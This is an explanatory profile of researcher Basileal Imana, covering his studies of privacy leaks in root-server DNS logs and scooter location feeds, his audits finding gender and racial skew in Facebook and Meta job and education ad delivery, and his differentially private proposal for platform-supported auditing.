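# Basileal Imana: from internet measurement to auditing advertising algorithms

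## Who is Basileal Imana, and what did he work on first?

Basileal Imana is a computer scientist who tests how social media platforms distribute advertisements for jobs, education and other opportunities. He earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at Trinity College in Hartford, Connecticut, in 2017 and a PhD at the University of Southern California (USC) in 2023, before becoming a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton University. His later work concerns ad delivery, the platform's automated choice of which users in an advertiser's target audience see an ad, and at what price. He studies it through algorithmic auditing, which means independently testing an algorithm to find out whether its results are lawful and fair to the people they affect. His first doctoral papers dealt instead with internet traffic records that network operators share with researchers, and with what can be learned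 from those records about people and organisations.

At Trinity he worked on hard computational problems with high-performance computers, according to the biography in *CITP Seminar* (2024), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). He and a fellow student, Venkata Suhas Maringanti, worked on one of these, the group Steiner problem, under the computer scientist Peter Yoon. Their first abstract is in Trinity College's *2014 Summer Research Symposium Abstract Book* (2014). The problem starts from a network of points sorted into groups, with a weight on every link, and asks for the tree with the lowest total weight that touches at least one point in each group. Chip designers face it when they lay out wiring, because a terminal often has many equivalent ports and a wire needs to reach only one of them. Exact solutions take too long on large circuits, so the team looked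 for approximate ones. The three described their method in *GPU-Accelerated VLSI Routing Using Group Steiner Trees*, a poster for a 2015 supercomputing conference. Their program treated every point as a possible root, divided the points among parallel processes on the Blue Waters supercomputer, and kept the tree with the lowest weight. On a graph of 3,168 points it ran 302 times as fast as the best known serial program, and on all their test graphs the weight of its tree was within 1% of the optimum.

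### The doctorate

John Heidemann and Aleksandra Korolova advised Imana at USC. Heidemann measures the internet. He is a research professor at the university and a principal scientist at its Information Sciences Institute, where he leads the ANT (Analysis of Network Traffic) Lab, according to the institute's *John Heidemann*. Korolova works on privacy and the social effects of algorithms. Korolova had been a research scientist at Google and a privacy adviser at Snap, and left USC for Princeton in 2022, according to Princeton Computer Science's *Aleksandra Korolova (on leave)*. Korolova's earlier projects include RAPPOR, a system for gathering statistics from users' software that Korolova describes as the first commercial deployment of differential privacy. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits what results reveal about any one person, obtained by adding noise to the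 results.

Imana's first papers were about the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet service that turns names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Paul Mockapetris invented DNS while working at the institute with Jon Postel, and it was first tested on 23 June 1983, according to USC Viterbi's *ISI Marks 20th Anniversary of Domain Name System* (2003). The institute still runs B-Root, one of the thirteen root servers at the top of the system. B-Root answers between 5 and 6 billion queries a day, according to USC Information Sciences Institute's *USC Maintains a Critical Piece of the Internet's Phone Book*. Both of Imana's DNS studies used data from B-Root's logs.

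Five grants from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and support from the Rose Foundation, a charitable grant-maker, paid for Imana's doctoral work. He defended his thesis, on methods for auditing social media algorithms, in August 2023, according to ANT Lab's *congratulations to Basileal Imana for his PhD*.

### How a DNS lookup works

When someone types www.example.com into a browser, a small program on their machine called the stub resolver sends the name to a recursive resolver. This server, usually run by an internet provider, university or employer, looks up names for many users by querying other DNS servers. If it has answered the same query recently, it returns the stored answer without contacting them.

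Otherwise it queries a hierarchy of authoritative servers, each responsible for one part of the naming system. It starts with a root server, which refers it to the servers for .com. Those refer it to the server for example.com, which supplies the address. The resolver passes the address to the user's machine and keeps a copy for as long as the authoritative server allows. In the traditional design, every query contains the full name, so the root server receives "www.example.com" although it needs only ".com".

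Network researchers call the traffic between users and the resolver "below the recursive" and the traffic between the resolver and the authoritative servers "above" it. Records from below expose people because each query carries the address of the machine that sent it. Records from above looked much safer because caching removes many queries before they get that far, and the rest carry the resolver's address, with the traffic of all its users mixed together. Jonathan Spring and Carly Huth had formalised this argument in 2012 and concluded that an observer above the resolver was very unlikely to reconstruct one user's activity. Operators and researchers relied on this view when they shared such data, which is useful for detecting malicious domains and studying attacks that flood a server with traffic.

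### What reaches the root server

As far as Imana, Korolova and Heidemann knew when they wrote *Enumerating Privacy Leaks in DNS Data Collected above the Recursive*, nobody had checked the assumption against real traffic. Imana presented this short paper at a workshop on DNS privacy in San Diego on 18 February 2018, according to ANT Lab's *New paper and talk* (2018). The paper starts from the fact that the resolver hides who is asking but doesn't change the question, which can itself be revealing.

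The team took about 48 hours of B-Root traffic from April 2017, some 5.7 billion queries and responses. They drew the first 100,000 messages from roughly every hour and kept only the queries that had received a successful answer. That left 1,085,703 queries, which they searched for numerical internet addresses and the names of sensitive websites.

In 42,846 queries, or 3.9% of the sample, the name contained an address in IPv4, the older and more common format. Nearly four fifths of these were reverse lookups, in which a computer has an address and wants the matching name. Mail servers and network administrators make them routinely, and Imana and his co-authors judged that they reveal little about individuals. Another 16% were checks against lists of addresses known for sending spam. Only 891 queries, 0.08% of the whole sample, might lead to a household, because they had the kind of name that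 internet providers and hosting companies assign to customers' equipment.

To identify sensitive sites, the authors used lists of about 6,000 popular domains from the web-ranking service Alexa, in the categories of gender, religion, ethnicity, health and lifestyle. They counted only the two query types that a browser makes when it visits a site. The lists matched 12,752 queries, 1.2% of the sample, and about half of the matches were in the gender category. Alexa's lists covered only part of each subject, so the count misses every sensitive site outside them. Because the authors chose whole categories, the count also includes visits that some readers wouldn't mind others knowing about, such as those to a religious newspaper.

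These figures are shares of queries and can't be converted into numbers of people. One query may stand for hundreds of visits because the resolver stores the answer, and a program can look up a domain name with no person involved. The researchers did not identify anyone. To link a customer's IP address to a person's name, an observer needs outside information, normally the provider's record of who held that address at the time. Once made, that link can last, since most North American providers leave even their changeable addresses in place for weeks.

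For sensitive sites, the privacy risk depends on how many people share the resolver. In an office of a hundred, only a few may be working at night, so a query at three in the morning points to one of them. Some security specialists had recommended that people run their own resolvers, which would stop their queries from being mixed with other people's. Imana and colleagues also described an active attack in which an adversary e-mails the target a link containing a unique, made-up name. No resolver can have the answer stored, so the query must go up to the authoritative servers, where the adversary is watching for it. They disproved the blanket assurance that nothing private gets past the resolver, but did not show how many people the leak endangers. They could not establish how often real resolvers serve only a handful of people, and left that measurement to later work.

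### Institutions

In their second study, *Institutional Privacy Risks in Sharing DNS Data*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) started from the point that mixing the traffic of a thousand employees hides each employee but not their employer. They defined institutional privacy as "confidentiality of digital footprints of an institution's internal activities by its personnel", and argued that organisations have their own reasons to want it, such as an undisclosed merger, coming layoffs or a correspondent they would rather not reveal.

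The risk applies to an organisation that runs its own recursive resolver and routes its traffic through its own Autonomous System, a block of the internet that it controls and that public registers list under its name. Large organisations typically do both. The study covers 66 of them in the United States: ten University of California schools, 24 Ivy League universities and small elite colleges, ten large listed companies, 13 airlines and nine government bodies. It excludes internet providers and hosting companies such as Google, because their traffic includes that of their customers.

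Sending an e-mail can trigger two kinds of DNS query, and anyone with a log of either kind can see which organisations are corresponding, though not what they write. Before a mail server can deliver a message, it sends a query of a type called MX, for "mail exchange", to find the machine that accepts mail for the recipient's domain. This query comes from the sender's numerical address and contains the recipient's domain. When the message arrives, many mail servers check the sender against a spam blacklist by writing the sender's numerical address into a DNS name and sending a query for that name to the blacklist service. This second query comes from the recipient's address and contains the sender's.

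Before sharing the logs, the operators of B-Root scrambled the last eight bits of every 32-bit IPv4 source address and left the first 24 unchanged. This protects a single machine, because it could now be any of 256. But an organisation that does its own routing typically owns at least the whole block of 256 addresses, so the scrambled address still belongs to that organisation, and a free public table lists the owner. The researchers who invented this kind of scrambling had proposed applying it to all 32 bits. But users of the data often need the first bits to work out where traffic comes from, and each extra bit the operator hides makes the logs less useful to them.

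In one week of B-Root data, from 9 to 15 January 2019, Imana and colleagues found several million MX and blacklist queries a day from all sources, and a second week looked much the same. Every sector in their sample appeared in the mail-related traffic. They then looked at who had asked for the mail servers of four politically contentious organisations, among them the data-analysis company Palantir and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US deportation agency. An address belonging to the US Department of Justice had asked for Palantir's mail server several times. A school board in Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, had asked for that of ICE. Both connections were public already: Palantir's work for government agencies had caused controversy, and the paper cites press coverage of deportation efforts in the parish. (In a blog post for the Asia-Pacific internet registry, APNIC's *Who emailed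 who?* (2021), Imana gave ICE as the source of the Palantir query. Imana and colleagues have the Justice Department in their conference slides as well as in the paper, so the blog post is probably a slip.)

They chose well-known cases on purpose. The data's legal agreement forbids researchers to undo the anonymisation, and the operators gave them permission on condition that they would not identify any relationship that was not yet public. This limit was sensible, but it means the claim that a determined adversary could find many unknown relationships rests on the volume of queries and on two examples that anyone could have confirmed from a newspaper.

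The same logs contained visits to sensitive websites. Imana and his coauthors used a commercial service to sort the domains by content, then counted queries from government offices, airlines and University of California schools to sites in categories such as adult, illegal, gambling, religion and LGBTQ+. In some categories the week's total was several hundred. The university counts are weak evidence about staff, since students use the same network.

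A query is also weaker evidence than it looks, because malware on an office computer can look up an adult site or try to send mail to strangers, and an institution can always blame an infection. The authors replied that few companies would want to choose between admitting an embarrassing visit and being known for poor security. For e-mail, they added, an observer can check whether traffic runs in both directions before drawing a conclusion.

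Their other large assumption was that resolvers still send full names. Since 2016 a standard for query name minimisation has let resolvers send each server only the part of the name it needs. The query to a root server then shows only that somebody wants something under .com. By 2021 measurements put adoption as high as 50%, so the leak at the root was already shrinking, and Imana and colleagues' main advice to institutions was to speed up adoption. An institution can also keep its own copy of the root data, which stops queries to the root but not to the servers below it. Handing all lookups to an outside company only gives that company the log. For operators who share data, the researchers saw a choice between scrambling the addresses completely and binding the recipients by contract. Where contracts are unenforceable, they called for research into stricter methods such as differential privacy.

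### Scooter trips

Imana had meanwhile helped test a method of that stricter kind on another type of shared data. *On the Data Fight Between Cities and Mobility Providers* (Baltra, Imana and colleagues, 2020) concerns a dispute in Los Angeles, where the transport department wanted electric-scooter companies to hand over detailed records of every trip. Imana is the second of four authors, after Guillermo Baltra and before Wuxuan Jiang and Korolova, and the paper does not list each author's contribution.

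The companies already published a live feed of where their parked scooters stood. Imana and his co-authors collected it from four companies for ten days in November 2019 and showed that it was enough for two of the city's main purposes, counting the scooters and seeing how they were spread across neighbourhoods. They also showed that the feed was riskier than its designers believed. When a scooter disappears from one place and reappears in another, the two entries give the start and end of a trip. The researchers rode scooters themselves and found their own rides among the reconstructed trips. Near a marijuana dispensary by a university campus, they saw one trip end and another begin five minutes later, which suggests a single customer. They did not trace where that rider had come from, although the data would have let them.

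Their remedy was to publish each scooter's position with random noise, under a rule called geo-indistinguishability, a relative of differential privacy for locations. For any two places x and x′ no more than a distance R apart, and any published position S, the rule requires

Pr(S | x) ≤ e^(εR) × Pr(S | x′)

where a smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. The authors set R at 250 metres and ε so that e^(εR) equals 6. A published position can then be at most six times as likely to come from one place as from another within 250 metres of it, and about half of the published positions land within 250 metres of the truth. On a night-time snapshot of the scooters of one company, Bird, the noise pushed 115 of them, 3% of the total, outside the city limits, some into the ocean, and cost the average neighbourhood four. A city could probably live with errors of that size. A live feed is a harder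 case than a snapshot, however: if the company drew fresh noise at every update, anyone could average the reports of a scooter that stood still and recover roughly where it was.

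## Why did he turn to advertising, and what did his audits find?

Imana traces his interest in auditing to Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes how automated decisions can harm poor people. One of its cases is an algorithm that matches homeless people in Los Angeles to housing. He told the Siegel Family Endowment, a foundation, that the more he studied algorithmic bias, the surer he became that platforms' self-policing was not enough and that outsiders had to check them too. Auditing also suited his training because it calls for the same adversarial thinking as security and privacy research. An auditor has to work out what an algorithm does without its owner's help, much as he had worked out in the DNS papers what a hostile observer could extract from a log.

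Job ads interested Imana because they come at the start of hiring. "You can't apply for a job you've never seen," he told the USC Viterbi School of Engineering in April 2021. He gave the example of a woman who wants to be a doctor but gets a lot of ads for medical assistants, because Facebook knows her gender and has learned that more medical assistants are women.

His work on internet measurement and advertising overlapped. His study of institutional privacy in DNS data and his first ad audit both came out in 2021, and Korolova lists them together in *CAREER*, a poster about an NSF grant. By the time he defended his thesis in August 2023, he was working mainly on advertising. The thesis, *Methods for Auditing Social Media Algorithms in the Public Interest*, is about relevance estimators, the models platforms use to score how relevant a post or ad is to a given user. He argues that these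 models bias the delivery of ads for opportunities, and that new auditing methods can detect the bias while preserving privacy. ANT Lab's summary describes three studies. Two are black-box audits, which use only what any advertiser can do and see. One tests job ads for gender bias, and the other tests education ads for racial bias. The third study proposes a way for platforms to let auditors query the relevance estimators directly.

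### The study he built on

The first complaints about discrimination on Facebook were about targeting, the advertiser's own choice of audience. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica showed that advertisers could exclude users by race from job and housing ads. Facebook settled several lawsuits in March 2019 and removed targeting by age and gender for housing, job and credit ads. But after an advertiser chooses an audience, Facebook still decides who in that audience sees the ad, a step called delivery. Each time Facebook has a slot to fill, eligible ads compete for it in an auction. The highest bid doesn't always win, because Facebook also weighs how likely people are to act on the ad and how relevant it expects this user to find it. As a result, an ad targeted at everyone can still be shown mostly to men.

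*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) showed that this happens. Korolova, but not Imana, was one of its six authors. The main difficulty was that an ad may reach mostly men for reasons unrelated to its content. More men may be online that day, or rival advertisers may be paying more to reach women. Budget alone changed the same ad's audience, from over 55% men on a very low budget to under 45% on a high one.

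They solved this by running ads at the same time, with the same budget and aimed at the same audience. Competition and time of day then affect all the ads equally, so if different people see them, the platform's algorithm must be treating the ads differently. Imana later used the method with two ads at a time, called paired ads.

An ad for bodybuilding reached an audience that was more than 75% male, and one for cosmetics reached an audience that was more than 90% female. To find out whether users' reactions caused the difference, the team made the pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but software could still read the image. The invisible pictures skewed delivery about as much as the visible ones, which suggests that Facebook classified the images automatically. Job ads for the lumber industry reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, while the audience was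 85% female for supermarket cashier ads and 75% Black for taxi company ads. Among housing ads, the estimated white share of the audience ranged from 27% for luxury rentals to 49% for cheap houses for sale.

Ali and colleagues called such differences skew, meaning that the people shown an ad differ in make-up from a comparison audience. They did not call all skew wrong, but wrote that skew in job and housing ads was potentially discriminatory in the legal sense. Their claims about lumber ads covered only their own ads.

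### Same job, different workforce

Facebook could have defended the lumber result by arguing that more men might be qualified for the work. That defence would fail for housing ads, where any skew by a protected characteristic is illegal, according to MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021). But Title VII, the US law against employment discrimination, lets an employer advertise by "bona fide occupational qualifications", meaning requirements necessary to do the job. It is unclear whether Title VII covers ad platforms, but if it does, a platform could argue that its algorithm was only finding qualified people.

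Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, designed their test to remove that argument. They looked for two employers who wanted the same qualifications but whose workforces differed by gender. If the algorithm considers only qualifications, both ads should reach about the same share of women. If it has absorbed the existing pattern of employment, the ad for the more male employer should reach more men. They found three such pairs:

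| Job | Employer with fewer women | Employer with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2% of drivers) | Instacart (over 50% of drivers) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (14% to 19%, depending on the source) | Netflix (35% of technical staff) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (17.9% across car dealerships) | Reeds Jewelers (62% across jewellery shops) |

The evidence for these imbalances is uneven. The Domino's figure comes from a British pay-gap report, although the ads were for drivers in North Carolina. The sales figures describe whole industries, not the two firms.

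For an audience, the team uploaded lists of names from North Carolina's public voter records, with roughly equal numbers of men and women. They wrote gender-neutral ads with a company logo or a picture of its office, linked each ad to a real vacancy and spent up to $50 on it. All the ads ran in February 2021, and each pair ran on both platforms with three different audiences. To judge whether a difference was larger than chance would produce, they used a standard test for comparing two proportions:

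Z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the shares of women among those who saw the first and second ad, s is the share for both ads combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the audience sizes. The numerator is the difference between the two ads' shares, and the denominator is the typical size of a difference due to chance alone. The authors counted a Z beyond 1.96 as skew, because chance produces one that large less than 5% of the time. They did not need to know how many women were online, since both ads drew on the same pool of users.

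### What Facebook did

On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a significant gender skew in the same direction as the real workforces. The audience was more male for Domino's ads than for Instacart's, for Nvidia's than for Netflix's, and for the car dealer's than for the jeweller's. To check whether wording taken from the job descriptions appealed more to one gender, the team ran the software ads with generic headlines and got similar results.

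The test's formula assumes independent people, but Imana and colleagues counted impressions, the number of times an ad was shown, so a user who saw an ad three times counts as three people. Repeat views are unlikely to explain the Facebook results. Z was 11 or more in the sales comparisons, and would fall to the threshold only if each person had seen the ad about thirty times.

Facebook could still argue that the advertiser's settings caused the skew. In these first runs the team had chosen "conversion", a setting that asks Facebook to find people likely to act on the ad, as most employers would. If men click more on ads for pizza-delivery jobs, the advertiser had arguably asked Facebook to show the ads to more men. So the researchers repeated the Facebook ads with a setting called "reach", which asks Facebook only to show the ad to as many people as possible. The gaps narrowed, but seven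 of the nine comparisons still showed significant skew. Korolova told The Intercept (2021) that users' past behaviour might well be the cause, and argued that if so, Facebook may be overruling advertisers who want a broad audience, in line with its own long-term business interests. A black-box audit can't settle the cause, because it shows who saw the ad but not how the algorithm chose them.

The study covered only three kinds of job, and Imana and his colleagues chose the pairs because they expected them to reveal bias, so the results can't be used to estimate what share of Facebook's job ads are skewed. They agreed that more jobs and more repetitions would increase confidence, but said that employers with a documented gender imbalance were hard to find without private datasets, and that the study had already taken months of preparation and cost close to $5,000. To guard against a chance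 result, they had covered both low-skilled and high-skilled work and repeated each experiment on different audiences. Piotr Sapiezynski, a lead author on the 2019 study who had no part in this one, called the design "very clean" in MIT Technology Review. He acknowledged that someone might argue that selling cars and selling jewellery take different qualifications, but considered the difference between delivering pizza and delivering groceries negligible.

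### What LinkedIn did

LinkedIn tells advertisers the county of the people who saw an ad, but not their gender. The team split North Carolina's counties into halves and uploaded lists of only men from one half and only women from the other, so they could infer a viewer's gender from the county LinkedIn reported. They also used audiences with the halves swapped.

But LinkedIn withholds the location when two or fewer people in a county have seen the ad. Imana told the Siegel Family Endowment that this left 30 to 40% of the recipients unclassified. The paper assumes that gender is spread evenly across the state's counties and concludes that the unclassified recipients do not distort the result much, which only LinkedIn could check.

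Eight of the nine LinkedIn comparisons showed no significant skew. The exception was one run of the sales pair, with a Z just above the threshold. The paper contradicts itself about the direction, calling the skew the opposite of what the authors expected but then describing more women seeing the jeweller's ad, which is what they did expect. A single weak result is unremarkable in any case, because even if LinkedIn's algorithm were perfectly neutral, nine tests would have more than a one-in-three chance of producing at least one false alarm.

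The eight negative results also don't prove that LinkedIn's delivery is neutral, because the samples were too small to detect a modest skew. In the one audience for which the paper gives full counts, women made up 54.5% of the classified impressions for Instacart and 49.2% for Domino's, a gap of about five points in the same direction as the gap between the companies' real workforces. With fewer than 500 classified impressions per ad, the gap had to exceed about six and a half points to count as significant, so a real five-point skew would probably have gone undetected. The test also covered only three kinds of job, one state's voters and one campaign setting. Imana and colleagues correctly wrote that they had failed to find skew on LinkedIn. Korolova suggested in The Independent that LinkedIn might be doing a better job of deliberately limiting bias.

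### How people responded

Nine news outlets covered the paper, including Reuters, the Associated Press and the Wall Street Journal, according to the USC Information Sciences Institute. It was runner-up for best student paper at the Web Conference in April 2021, placing second among 355 accepted papers.

Facebook did not dispute the findings. Its spokesmen gave reporters the same statement, which said that the system uses many signals to show people the ads that will interest them most. It added that the company understood the concerns and had teams working on fairness. LinkedIn said that the study matched its own review of job ads, according to DW's *Study unveils gender bias in Facebook job ads* (2021). Korolova told MIT Technology Review that Facebook's ad delivery had not noticeably changed since 2019, and that Facebook had not taken up an offer of help. Imana was also surprised, telling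 the USC Viterbi School of Engineering that Facebook had restricted what advertisers could do but had made little progress on its own algorithms. He suggested switching off delivery optimisation for job ads as a short-term remedy. Another option was to limit how far the shares of men and women who see an ad may differ. He acknowledged that either change would affect Facebook's business and the relevance of its ads.

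### Ads for colleges

Imana's second thesis study moved from gender in job ads to race in higher education ads. By then Meta, Facebook's renamed parent company, had agreed in a legal settlement to reduce bias in the delivery of housing ads, and had extended the change to job and credit ads but not education ads. The study appeared in 2024 as Imana, Korolova and Heidemann's *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*. Its ads ran from April 2023 to April 2024, so some ran after he had defended his thesis.

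This time they used the racial imbalance between for-profit and public colleges. Black students make up 25% of enrolment at American for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. For-profit colleges have historically aimed their recruitment at racial minorities, and studies have found that their students default on loans more often and earn less than comparable students elsewhere. An algorithm trained on past behaviour might therefore steer Black users towards the worse option.

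To keep the two offers in each pair similar, the team chose colleges that admit about half or more of their applicants and offer part-time degrees online. Each had at least 5,000 students and was already advertising on Meta. The team paired Strayer University, where 79% of students are Black, with Colorado State University, where 7% are. The other pairs were American InterContinental University with Fort Hays State University, and Monroe College with Arizona State University.

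Meta does not report the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers again used location as a stand-in. Using North Carolina's voter records, which include race, they built audiences of 15,000 Black voters from one group of media markets (the regions by which Meta reports delivery) and 15,000 white voters from another, then repeated each test with the regions swapped. They ignored anyone who saw the ad outside these regions. This time they counted reach, the number of different people who saw the ad, to avoid counting repeated views. At least 1,500 people saw each ad.

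The first ads were deliberately plain, with a campus photograph or logo and the same headline apart from the school's name. In all six tests the for-profit college's ad went to a larger share of Black users than the public college's, and the difference was significant in all but one run of the American InterContinental pair. In one test of Strayer against Colorado State, the gap was seven percentage points.

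The team next used ads modelled on the schools' real campaigns. The for-profit colleges had more often pictured Black people and the public colleges white people, so the team chose one typical ad of each kind. The gaps widened, reaching 11 points in one test of the Strayer pair, and were statistically significant for all three pairs. Part of this difference came from the schools' own choice of pictures, which the algorithm then amplified. The team also advertised DeVry, Grand Canyon and Keiser, three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. Black users made up a larger share of the audience for all three ads than for the public universities' ads, and the difference was statistically significant in two cases. The DeVry ad's audience was 52% Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State's. A university that had since changed its marketing and aimed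 its ads evenly could still get a skewed audience without knowing it.

All these results held after the team corrected for running several tests at once, a correction missing from the job-ad paper. When the team repeated the experiment with whole states instead of media markets, the results also showed skew but varied more. One for-profit ad had an audience that was 52% Black when the team drew Black voters from Florida and white voters from North Carolina, and 70% Black when it swapped the states. A single ad's audience is therefore poor evidence about bias, and only a comparison between two ads run at the same time is informative.

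Colleges are harder to match than driving jobs. A user may know one school's name or have relatives who went there. Either could make that school's ad more relevant to the user, and both may correlate with race. Imana and colleagues tried to limit these effects by avoiding elite schools and choosing audiences with no particular tie to the colleges' locations, but they could not rule these effects out.

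Their legal argument is meant to work even so. It relies on disparate impact, a doctrine under which a significant difference in outcomes by race can support a discrimination claim, whatever the cause. The platform must then justify the difference. If familiarity with a school explains the skew, Meta would have to show that, and it has the data to do so. The argument is weaker on whether the law covers Meta at all. The researchers cite federal civil rights law, which bars racial discrimination by schools that receive federal money, and the District of Columbia's broader Human Rights Act, but they say only that such protections may apply to ad platforms.

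## How did he propose to give auditors access without exposing users?

All of Imana's black-box audits had to work around information that the platform withheld from ordinary advertisers. The remaining study of his thesis examined how platforms could safely give researchers more access. In *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2022) proposed that platforms should let approved researchers query their relevance estimators, but should add noise to the answers so that they reveal very little about any one user. They called this platform-supported auditing. They released the paper in July 2022 and published it in a journal in April 2023.

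### The trouble with auditing from outside

Imana and his co-authors drew partly on their own experience. Workarounds such as inferring gender from counties on LinkedIn introduce errors, and their method of pairing employers does not extend to housing ads or to race. Progress was also slow. Latanya Sweeney published the first evidence of biased ad delivery, on Google, in 2013, and Ali and colleagues isolated the algorithm's role in it six years later.

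Other kinds of outside audit also have limits. Some researchers ask volunteers to install browser extensions that record what they see, but these work only on desktop computers, and 98.3% of Facebook's users reach it through a phone app. Fake accounts are expensive because each may need its own hardware and a verified phone number. Ordinary users can report a bad post but not a job ad they never saw. A platform can also shut an audit down, as Facebook did when it blocked the accounts that a New York University project used to study its ads.

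Imana and his co-authors chose to audit the relevance estimator because the big platforms all depend on one. It ranks posts in a user's feed and adjusts advertisers' bids in an ad auction. Facebook calls the result an "estimated action rate", LinkedIn a "relevancy score" and Twitter a "quality score", but the purpose is much the same, so one auditing method could work for all of them. An auditor who sees the scores also doesn't have to account for who was online that day or what rival advertisers were paying.

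### The audit step by step

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether LinkedIn's algorithm favours men for an engineering job. The auditor writes a trial ad, draws up a list of people whose gender is known, and uploads the men and the women separately. The people on the list could be volunteers who, unlike the North Carolina voters in the earlier audits, had agreed to take part and could say whether they were qualified for the job. They could also give their usernames, so the platform could find all of them. Its ordinary advertising tools match only some of the names on a list. Volunteers may not be typical users, so Imana and his co-authors also suggested that the platform could supply a random sample of users who had disclosed the relevant attribute.

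The platform then runs its estimator on each person to score how likely that person is to engage with the ad. It has to use the same model it uses in its real business and hold the time of day and session length constant, so that any difference in scores comes from what it knows about the people.

Next, the platform counts how many people in each group received each score, adds a random number to every count, and sends the auditor only these noisy counts. The auditor uses them to compare the two groups, but never sees an individual's score, the user data behind it, or the model's code, weights and training data.

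The platform has to withhold individual scores because the scores themselves can reveal private information about users. If it rates an ad for disability insurance as highly relevant to someone, that person may well be disabled or caring for someone who is.

### How the noise protects a person

Exact counts would not be safe either. Suppose an auditor submits a list of 2,000 women and already knows that 399 of the first 1,999 received the highest score. If the platform reports that 400 women received it, the auditor learns the last woman's score.

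Differential privacy prevents this. It requires that for any two lists D₁ and D₂ that differ by one person, and any set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S]

where M is the procedure that produces the noisy result. This has the same form as the rule for scooter positions, with people in place of locations, and again a smaller ε means more privacy. To satisfy it, the platform draws the noise for each count from a Laplace distribution, which has its peak at zero and an average size of 1/ε.

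With ε set at 1, the noise averages one person in either direction. Any figure the platform reports is at most e (about 2.7) times as likely if the last woman received the highest score as if she did not. An auditor who initially thought the chances were even can become at most 73% sure that she did. With ε at 0.1, the noise averages ten people, and the auditor can become at most 52.5% sure. Ten people out of 2,000 is half a percentage point, which hardly matters when comparing thousands of men with thousands of women.

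As with the scooters, repetition weakens the protection because the noise averages out. Differential privacy limits this with a privacy budget. Two queries at ε = 1 together give only the protection of one query at ε = 2, and the platform stops answering when the budget runs out. Imana and colleagues left open how to divide the budget among queries and how often to refill it. This is a large gap because the scheme is meant to let researchers study many kinds of ad, and each new query about the same volunteers uses up some of their budget.

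### What privacy costs

For job ads, the authors measured fairness by equality of opportunity, an established standard under which qualified people should have the same chance of a good outcome whatever group they belong to. Here, qualified men and qualified women should be equally likely to receive any given score. Because real samples never match perfectly, the auditor allows a gap, α. For each score, the auditor compares the share of qualified people in each group who received it. The algorithm passes if the largest difference is no more than α.

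The authors then calculated how many qualified people the auditor needs from each group:

Without noise: n ≥ (2/α²) × ln(2|A||Y|/δ)

With noise: n ≥ (8/α²) × ln(3|A||Y|/δ)

|A| is the number of groups, |Y| the number of possible scores, and δ the accepted chance of a wrong result. With two groups, scores from 1 to 100, a permitted gap of 0.2 and 95% confidence, the auditor needs 450 people per group without noise and 1,879 with it, or 4.17 times as many. Most of the increase comes from one step in the proof. The authors set aside half of the tolerable error for the noise, which leaves half for the luck of the sample, and halving the permitted sampling error takes four times as many people. They proved that the factor can never exceed 6.34, and for realistic audits it stays close to 4.

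Even that figure is cautious, and a real audit would probably need a much smaller increase. In the example, the proof allows for the noise to shift a count by about 94 people, but at ε = 1 the noise typically shifts a count by one.

The size of the permitted gap matters far more. The authors chose 0.2 because it is comparable to the "four-fifths rule", a common American test for discrimination in hiring. But the gaps Imana found in college ads were mostly smaller than 0.2. By the same formulas, an auditor who wanted to hold a platform to a gap of 0.05 would need about 7,200 qualified people per group without noise and 30,000 with it. Finding that many volunteers would be much harder than uploading names from a voter file.

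The example also has a weakness unrelated to privacy. With 100 possible scores, only a few people receive each one, so a very biased algorithm can pass. If women's scores were spread evenly from 1 to 50 and men's from 51 to 100, every man would outscore every woman, yet the groups would differ by only two percentage points at any score. The paper's version for continuous scores would detect this because it compares the share of each group scoring above a given level. An auditor would do better to use that version throughout. This would mean adding up noisy counts, which increases the noise, but with 1,879 people per group and ε = 1, the total noise would still typically be under 1% of the group.

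Equal scores would not guarantee equal audiences, because other factors, such as the advertiser's budget, also influence who sees an ad. The framework can show whether the platform's model treats groups differently, but an auditor would still need to run real ads to learn who sees them.

### Privacy and the platforms' other objections

Platforms had often cited privacy as the reason for sharing so little. Facebook, for example, argued that European data protection law limited what it could give researchers. Imana told the Siegel Family Endowment that privacy is an important risk to address but "not a hurdle to increasing transparency". In the job-ad audit, he and his colleagues had already asked platforms to replace improvised privacy measures with differential privacy, because an auditor can calculate exactly how its noise affects the statistics.

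The calculation supports him on user privacy, provided somebody sets a sensible budget. But when he and his colleagues approached platforms about working together, the companies had other worries as well. They wanted to protect their trade secrets, feared that malicious actors would abuse the system, and saw a risk in measuring bias before they had a remedy ready.

The design protects against abuse fairly well. Differential privacy holds even against a dishonest auditor, and the authors expected regulators to vet everyone who used the system. The design protects trade secrets less well. Auditors don't get the code, but differential privacy covers people and not the algorithm, and the authors set no limit on what someone could work out about the model from many queries. An auditor would learn which ads a platform considers relevant to which groups, and a competitor might pay for that information.

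The framework doesn't provide a way to fix the biases an audit finds. A company's reluctance is understandable, because confirming a bias it can't yet fix would create evidence against it. But the same objection applies to any audit that works, and leaving the bias unmeasured doesn't help users.

The scheme also depends on the platform's honesty. A company could run a cleaned-up model for auditors and keep the biased one for business, and the noisy counts would not reveal this. Imana and his co-authors acknowledged that this was a strong assumption. They argued that legal penalties and the fear of embarrassment would keep platforms honest, and pointed to what Volkswagen paid for breaking emissions rules. Volkswagen is an awkward example, since it had cheated on official tests for years before outsiders caught it. Imana and his co-authors left technical checks for cheating to future work.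 Black-box audits could be one such check, because a platform can't easily fake who sees a real ad.

### The two laws

The authors expected the law to make platforms cooperate. They had in mind the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), passed in 2022, and a proposed American law, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act (PATA). Both provide for vetted researchers to get data from large platforms, but neither sets out a technical method, which the framework was meant to supply.

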